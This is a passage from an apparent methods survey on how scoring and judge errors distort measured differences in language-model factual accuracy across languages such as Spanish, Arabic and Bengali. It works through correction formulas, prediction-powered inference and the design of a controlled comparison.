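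Adding evidence can also bring in pages about the wrong subject. For their dataset of rivers, disasters and cars, Braslavski and colleagues collected the top ten results of a Wikipedia search for each title. English Wikipedia has articles on eight Colorado Rivers, and thousands of the rivers in their pool share a name with another river. For the least-viewed subjects, they also collected every page that links to the subject's own article, since such a link identifies the right subject. GPT-5's Chinese score fell after they added search pages, which suggests that a wider source needs a good way of choosing passages. Gemini's separate queries for each claim may have helped it avoid that problem.

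### Splitting a measured gap

Once people with web access have labelled the claims, it is possible to calculate how much of a measured gap comes from scoring. Let *m*_A and *m*_B be the measured scores of two languages, A and B, each with its own *p*, *s* and *f*. Now imagine that the pipeline treated the texts in B exactly as it treats those in A. Their score would be

$$m^*=s_A\,p_B+f_A\,(1-p_B)$$

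The difference between *m*_A and *m** comes only from true precision, and the difference between *m** and *m*_B comes only from scoring. Adding the two gives

$$m_A-m_B=(s_A-f_A)(p_A-p_B)+(s_A-s_B)\,p_B+(f_A-f_B)(1-p_B)$$

The first term is the real difference in precision, scaled by how well the pipeline separates true claims from false ones in A. The middle term is the effect of accepting more true claims in A than in B, and the last is the effect of accepting more false ones.

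Vu and colleagues' error table has everything the formula needs. For GPT-4's texts and eight Wikipedia passages, it divides all claims as follows:

| Language | True, accepted (%) | True, rejected (%) | False, accepted (%) | False, rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.1 | 25.2 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Arabic | 72.1 | 20.1 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| Bengali | 52.8 | 44.7 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

In Spanish, *p* is 0.721 + 0.252 = 0.973, *s* is 0.721/0.973 = 0.741 and *f* is 0.008/0.027 = 0.296. In Bengali, *p* is 0.975, *s* is 0.542 and *f* is 0.080. The gap of 19.9 points then splits into

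$$0.445\times(-0.002)+0.199\times0.975+0.216\times0.025\approx-0.001+0.194+0.005$$

Almost the entire gap is scoring error. The pipeline rejected 46% of the true Bengali claims but 26% of the true Spanish ones, and if anything, the Bengali texts were very slightly more accurate. The same calculation gives these results for the other comparisons, all in points:

| Texts and languages | True gap | Measured gap | From precision | From accepting true claims | From accepting false claims |
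|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Spanish minus Bengali | −0.2 | 19.9 | −0.1 | 19.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4, Spanish minus Arabic | 5.1 | −0.8 | 2.3 | −3.8 | 0.7 |
| Gemini, Spanish minus Bengali | 0.9 | 19.5 | 0.5 | 16.4 | 2.6 |
| Gemini, Spanish minus Arabic | 13.1 | 6.8 | 7.2 | −1.3 | 0.9 |

The Arabic rows have the opposite problem. Gemini's Spanish biographies are 13 points more accurate than its Arabic ones, but the pipeline measures a difference of only about 7. Most of the loss comes from the factor *s* − *f*, which is 0.55 in Spanish and would shrink the difference to about 7 even if the pipeline treated both languages alike. Bias towards Arabic doesn't explain the loss, because the two scoring terms nearly cancel out. With GPT-4's texts, the same shrinkage and a higher acceptance rate for true Arabic claims turn a 5-point Spanish advantage into a deficit of almost a point.

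A study that used this pipeline would have reported a large Bengali deficit that doesn't exist and understated or missed the Arabic one. Web search reduces both errors. For Gemini's texts, it lowers the measured gap between Spanish and Bengali to 6 points and raises the gap between Spanish and Arabic to 9.

The split depends slightly on which language supplies the baseline. Precision accounts for 7.2 points of Gemini's gap with the Spanish rates as the baseline, and 7.9 points with the Arabic rates. The choice could matter more where both precision and scoring differ a lot.

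The labels are a larger source of uncertainty. In different places, Vu and colleagues give the true precision of GPT-4's Arabic texts as 90.5% or 92.2%, and that of Gemini's as 69.2%, 69.8% or 70.4%, without explaining the differences. Depending on the figures used, the true gap between Spanish and Arabic is 12 to 14 points for Gemini and 5 to 7 for GPT-4, so the choice doesn't change the conclusions.

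With 32 biographies per language, chance matters more than these mismatches. If precision had a standard deviation of 20 points across biographies, the difference between two languages would have a standard error of 5 points. A 13-point gap would then probably be real, but a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. The 20-point Bengali shortfall is more reliable because it comes from comparing two sets of verdicts on the same claims.

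The samples for the three languages also contain different people. Gemini's lower precision in Arabic may mean that it recalls less when writing Arabic, or that the people in the Arabic set are harder to write about in any language. The formula separates the effect of scoring from true precision, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations. To do that, native speakers would have to check biographies of the same people in each language against the web.

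## Correcting for scoring errors and separating the two causes

A researcher who knows the acceptance rates *s* and *f* can run the equation for the measured score backwards. Solving *m* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) for true precision gives

$$p=\frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models as judges. People label a sample of the judge's verdicts to estimate *s* and *f*, and the formula then corrects the score for a much larger set.

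The result is fragile. For GPT-4's Bengali biographies, *m* is 0.53, *f* is 0.08 and *s* is 0.54, so *p* is 0.45/0.46, or about 0.98. If *s* were 0.59, the same score would give 0.45/0.51, or about 0.88. In general, small errors Δ*s* and Δ*f* change the answer by

$$\Delta p\approx-\frac{p\,\Delta s+(1-p)\,\Delta f}{s-f}$$

Nearly all of these Bengali claims are true, so an error in *s* matters about 40 times as much as an equal error in *f*. Measuring *s* to within five points takes nearly 400 labelled true claims, and more if claims from the same biography share errors.

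The formula is of little use when the judge barely separates true claims from false ones. In the test by Park and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 88% of true Korean sentences and 70% of false ones. At those rates, an error of one point in *m* moves *p* by more than five points. The formula can also give impossible values: it exceeds 100% when *m* is above *s*, and *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that it turns negative when *m* is below the false-positive rate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge found no defects in a batch of an AI agent's conversations where people had confirmed 23, and the correction couldn't recover any.

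A corrected score therefore needs an interval that includes the uncertainty in *s* and *f*. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) calculates such an interval for a model that judged whether points raised by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The researchers estimated the model's error rates from human labels. They then redrew the papers and both error rates at random 10,000 times, recomputed the corrected share each time and reported the middle 95% of the results. The same method would work for biographies by redrawing the people instead of the papers.

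### Borrowing error rates

Labels are expensive, so it is tempting to measure *s* and *f* once and reuse them. The data of Vu and colleagues allow a test of this. The next table corrects the scores that the Gemini judge gave GPT-4's biographies, first with the rates it had on Gemini's biographies in the same language, then with the rates it had on GPT-4's Spanish ones:

| GPT-4's texts | Measured (%) | Rates from Gemini's texts (%) | Rates from Spanish (%) | Native speakers with the web (%) |
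|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.9 | 100 | 97 | 97.3 |
| Arabic | 73.7 | 98 | 99 | 92.2 |
| Bengali | 53.0 | 100 | 53 | 97.5 |

Correcting the scores with the judge's error rates on another model's texts in the same language removes the false Bengali deficit. However, it makes the Arabic score about 6 points too high, mainly because the judge accepts 78% of the true claims in GPT-4's Arabic texts but only 75% in Gemini's. Using the error rates from Spanish texts for both languages raises the Spanish score to 97% but leaves the Bengali score at 53%, so the false deficit grows from 20 points to 44.

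Other judges also perform differently across languages. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), the scores of a judge trained on English data correlated with the reference scores at 0.84 in English, 0.77 in Spanish and 0.59 in Basque. According to *Catching One in Five*, error rates for one unit, such as a kind of error, give only a rough correction for a score that counts another, such as single replies. So if *m* is a share of claims, *s* and *f* must also be measured on claims.

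### Adding a small human-labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference avoids borrowed rates. The judge scores all the texts, people label a random sample of the same claims, and the average difference between people and judge corrects the total:

$$\hat p=\bar J_N+(\bar Y_n-\bar J_n)$$

Here *J̄*_N is the share of all *N* claims that the judge accepts, and *Ȳ*_n and *J̄*_n are the shares that people and the judge accept in the sample of *n*. Suppose the judge accepts 53% of 5,000 Bengali claims, and in a sample of 300 of them, people accept 97% and the judge accepts 52%. The estimate is 53 + (97 − 52) = 98%. This method requires no assumptions about *s* and *f*, but the sample must be random and the human labels correct.

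The correction removes bias, but *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) explains that the result can be less precise than the human labels alone if the judge's labels correlate poorly with them. This happens with GPT-4's Bengali biographies. If claims were independent, the standard error would be about 0.9 points with 300 human labels alone and 2.9 points after combining them with the page-based judge.

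A refined version, PPI++, therefore multiplies both judge terms by a weight that it estimates from the data. With the best weight and many unlabelled claims, a yes-or-no judge reduces the number of human labels needed by the fraction

$$R^2=\frac{p(1-p)(s-f)^2}{m(1-m)}$$

This figure is only 2% for GPT-4's Bengali texts with the page-based judge, but 38% for Gemini's Bengali texts, which contain more errors, with a judge that has Google Search. An automatic judge saves little human work when the texts are almost entirely true.

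Each language also needs its own correction. A single correction estimated from equal samples of GPT-4's Spanish and Bengali claims would add about 34 points to both scores, giving an impossible 107% for Spanish and 87% for Bengali and leaving the false 20-point gap unchanged. Fisch and colleagues' stratified method corrects each group separately and then combines the results. The groups could be languages, or local and international figures within a language.

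They tested it on *SEAHORSE* (2023), a collection of summaries in six languages with human ratings, including whether the source article supports everything in the summary. This appears to be the only multilingual use of prediction-powered inference, and it doesn't involve facts a model recalls from memory.

*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation* presents a method that can help when each group has few labels. It uses labels from other tasks to adjust the judge but keeps a separate correction for each task, and languages could take the place of tasks. Its proofs imply that the extra labels improve on PPI++ only if the relation between the judge's score and the truth isn't a straight line. The judge would therefore have to return a graded confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict, which has only two values, because two points always lie on a line.

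Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, correct scores without human labels. They start with a table of average scores by language and judge model. From each entry, they subtract that language's average and that judge's average, then add back the overall average. The remainder is the difference between the judge's score in that language and the score the averages predict, and they remove it. This can make judges more consistent with one another. But if every judge scores Bengali 10 points too low, the error stays in the Bengali average and can't be distinguished from less accurate text.

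### What a few hundred ratings revealed

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, checked a judge's verdicts on random samples of responses in six languages, including English. The responses came from ten open models answering short questions and multiple-choice exams. The five researchers, all native or fluent speakers of the languages they covered, rated 180 responses per requested language without seeing the judge's verdicts.

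LSQA is a set of questions about the history, geography and culture of places where the six languages are spoken. On these questions, the judge's score matched the human score for English and Korean answers, but was 11 points too low for Chinese and 14 too low for Hindi. Each figure comes from only about 50 responses, so the 14-point correction for Hindi has a standard error of roughly 6 points.

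On the translated exam MMMLU, the judge accepted 66% of the responses and the people accepted 38%, partly because the people also rejected responses that chose the correct option but explained it wrongly. By the judge's labels, accuracy was 4 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones. Matching the chosen option to the answer key instead gave a gap of 20 points. Yeom and colleagues treat this as an upper limit because they found major defects in up to 10 of the 24 Hindi exam items they inspected.

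### Corrected error rates in 30 languages

Another correction changed the ranking of languages in a large study of long answers. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš trained a detector that takes an answer and the relevant Wikipedia article and marks the wrong tokens in the answer. They machine-translated about 30,000 English answers with artificial errors into 30 languages and trained a version of Llama 3 8B on the translations. The languages range from German and Chinese to Basque and Sindhi, but don't include English.

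To measure the detector's own errors, the researchers had GPT-4 write answers to 300 questions in each language and insert mistakes of six kinds, such as wrong names and invented events. For Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, paid annotators then marked the mistakes. These human labels aren't fully independent of GPT-4's, because annotators qualified by reaching 40% agreement with GPT-4 on ten samples, and where five people had labelled the same text, the researchers kept the labels closest to GPT-4's. The annotators thought only about 40% of the mistakes were likely to fool a reader.

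The estimated error rate for language *l* is

$$HR_l=\frac{P_l\,H_l}{R_l\,N_l}\times100$$

where *H* is the number of tokens the detector marks and *N* the total number of tokens. Precision *P* is the share of marked tokens that are really wrong, and recall *R* is the share of wrong tokens that the detector marks. Multiplying by *P* removes false alarms, and dividing by *R* adds the errors it missed.

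Islam and colleagues applied this to answers from 11 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4 had written the 51,133 questions from Wikipedia articles in each language. The main results were:

- Average rates across languages ranged from 7% to 12% of tokens, depending on the model.
- The rate was lowest in Sindhi, at 5.8%, and highest in Hebrew, at 16.8%. It had no correlation with a language's share of web text or the size of its Wikipedia.
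- Models wrote longer answers in languages with more training text. These contained more wrong tokens, but length and error rate were almost unrelated across languages (*r* = −0.05).
- Small models made more errors than large ones overall, though the larger Gemma model did slightly worse than the smaller one.
- Model families that support more languages had higher rates (*r* = 0.88, *p* = 0.049). Those two figures imply only about five data points, and the families differ in many other ways.

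The correction creates most of the contrast between Hebrew and Sindhi. In Hebrew, precision is 83% and recall is 33%, so the formula multiplies the detections by 2.5. In Sindhi, the factor is 1.2. Dividing the published rates by these factors shows that the detector marked about 6.7% of the Hebrew tokens and 4.9% of the Sindhi ones. If the true Hebrew recall were 43%, the published Hebrew rate of 16.8% would fall to about 13%.

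The estimated error rates also depend on whether GPT-4 or humans labelled the test data. For Llama 3 8B, German has a higher error rate than Arabic with GPT-4's labels (11.5% against 9.2%) but a lower one with the human labels (8.7% against 10.2%). Islam and colleagues defend using GPT-4's labels in the other 25 languages by citing a correlation of 0.83 between the two sets of estimates. But both sets start from the same detections and differ only in one factor per language, so they were likely to correlate anyway.

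Another problem is that precision depends on how common errors are. Suppose a detector finds 70% of wrong tokens and wrongly marks 10% of correct ones. In test texts where half the tokens are wrong, its precision is 0.35/0.40, or 88%. In real answers where 10% are wrong, it marks 7% + 9% = 16% of all tokens. With the precision from the test texts, the formula gives 0.88 × 0.16/0.70, or 20%, twice the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.16 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10), which is the correct 10%. The human-labelled test answers were written to be three to five sentences long and average almost four marked errors each, so errors are probably more common in them than in ordinary answers.

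The lack of a link with training text is therefore weak evidence that models are equally accurate in all languages, especially since each language had its own questions. The finding on model size is more reliable because the same factor applies to every model in a language, so it can't change their ranking. Thoresen and Smart have since released artificial errors in 215 languages. This makes such detectors easier to train but doesn't show how often they fail on real text.

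### A controlled comparison

A correction gives a better estimate of *p* for each set of texts. To attribute the remaining difference to the language, the texts also have to be comparable. For English and Bengali, a study could proceed as follows:

1. **Use the same people in both languages.** The sample should include people known mainly in Bengal, people known mainly in English-speaking countries and people known worldwide. Shafayat and colleagues and Chataigner and colleagues used the same people throughout, but chose heads of government or people with pages in 19 Wikipedias.
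2. **Generate every biography ten times.** The three wordings that Chataigner and colleagues used come closest. No study appears to have repeated identical requests for long texts in several languages. The researchers should also record the language of each answer, since only 61% of the responses that Yeom and colleagues sampled were in the requested one.
3. **Score every text in the original and in translation.** Vu and colleagues did this with biographies. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (2025) did it more simply, by searching for expected keywords in answers to school questions in 12 languages and in their English translations.
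4. **Check all claims against one pooled reference.** The pool would contain web pages and Wikipedia articles in both languages. Wikipedia alone is too narrow even in English, where *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that it supports only two fifths of the claims that the web supports. Shafayat and colleagues pooled Wikipedia editions, but only to check English texts. No study appears to have used one pool for texts written in several languages.
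5. **Have native speakers label random claims, including English ones.** Yeom and colleagues did this for short answers, and Vu and colleagues for biographies without English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends that people check at least part of the data and that researchers report how certain the results are.
6. **Translate the English biographies into Bengali and score them beside the native ones.** This is the key control, because it puts what the model recalls in English through the Bengali scorer. No study appears to have done it for long texts.

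Lu and colleagues ran the closest test to the last step, having a small model translate a question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. The model did poorly because translation errors accumulated. The test also scored only final short answers, so it can't separate recall from scoring. Shafayat and colleagues translated English biographies to test their scorer, but had no native texts by the same model about the same people to compare them with.

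Giving a model the same instructions in each language does not replace this control. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian with identical settings. They report that a judge's coherence rankings hardly agreed between some of the languages. They attribute this to the judge but concede that the dialogues themselves may differ in quality. Their published average coherence scores also rank the six models almost identically in all three languages, which is hard to reconcile with the reported disagreement.

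### An invented result

Suppose the study covers 100 people and produces these scores:

| | English scorer (%) | Bengali scorer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English biographies | 84.3 | 68.5 (translated) |
| Bengali biographies | 76.6 (translated) | 58.0 |

The first row gives scores for the same biographies before and after translation into Bengali. Their score falls by 15.8 points, and since the model's knowledge can't have changed, the loss must come from scoring or translation. An ordinary study would compare 84.3% with 58.0% and report a gap of 26.3 points without separating out this loss.

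In each column, the scorer stays the same and the biographies differ. Native speakers label ten random claims per person from each set. In the English biographies, the English scorer accepts 92% of the true claims and 15% of the false ones. In their Bengali translations, the Bengali scorer accepts 75% and 10%. Dividing the difference in each column by *s* − *f* gives two estimates of the knowledge gap:

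$$\frac{84.3-76.6}{0.92-0.15}=10.0,\qquad\frac{68.5-58.0}{0.75-0.10}\approx16.2$$

The two estimates should agree if each scorer treats native and translated text alike. They don't agree here, so the knowledge gap has to be calculated from the labels. By the labels, 90% of the English claims and 80% of the Bengali ones are true, a gap of 10 points. With 1,000 labels per language, its standard error would be about 1.6 points if claims were independent, and somewhat more in practice. The second estimate is too high because the Bengali scorer accepts only 70% of the true claims in native Bengali texts, compared with 75% in translated ones.

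Splitting the measured gap as before, precision accounts for 0.77 × 10 = 7.7 of the 26.3 points and scoring for the other 18.6.

The ten versions of each biography then help explain the 10-point knowledge gap. Suppose that keeping only the most frequent version of each fact raises precision from 90% to 92% in English and from 80% to 87% in Bengali. The gap shrinks to 5 points, so about half of it comes from less stable recall in Bengali. The rest comes from facts that the model can't recall in Bengali or for which its most frequent answer is wrong.

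### What would still mislead

Translation can hide errors in a text by correcting them. If a Bengali sentence garbles the name of a university, a translator may supply the right one, and the English scorer then accepts a claim that a Bengali reader would find wrong. In *Found in Translation* (2025), human raters gave machine translations of model answers an average of 4.26 out of 5 for preserving the information, but a translation could earn such a rating and still change one date per biography. A stricter check would be to plant known errors in Bengali texts and count how many survive translation.

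The judge may also favor translated text over native text, as in the invented example. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) describes a test for this. A judge compares a human-written answer with a version translated into another language and back, then compares them again in the reverse order. The researchers count how often the judge picks the translated version among the cases where it picks the same version both times. Running the same comparison with true claims would show whether the key control makes the Bengali scorer look better than it is.

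Some local facts appear nowhere on the web. Suppose that native speakers confirm 800 of the 1,000 Bengali claims, refute 80 and can't settle 120, while for English the numbers are 900, 60 and 40. True precision is between 80% and 92% in Bengali and between 90% and 94% in English, so the knowledge gap could be from −2 to 14 points. If unsettled claims are equally likely to be true in both languages, the range narrows to between 2 and 10 points. Counting every unsettled claim as false, as FActScore does, gives the largest gap in that narrower range, 10 points. Local newspapers, printed reference books or people who know the subject could settle some of these claims.

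The biographies also cover different facts. For example, the English ones might contain 60 claims on average and the Bengali ones 35, with 20 in common. If 19 of the shared claims are true in English and 18 in Bengali, the gap on shared facts is 5 points, although it is 10 over the whole texts. The 10-point figure describes what readers get, while the 5-point figure compares recall of the same facts. Neither measures whether the model can recall in Bengali the 40 English claims that the Bengali biographies leave out. To find out, the researchers would have to ask about each one directly.
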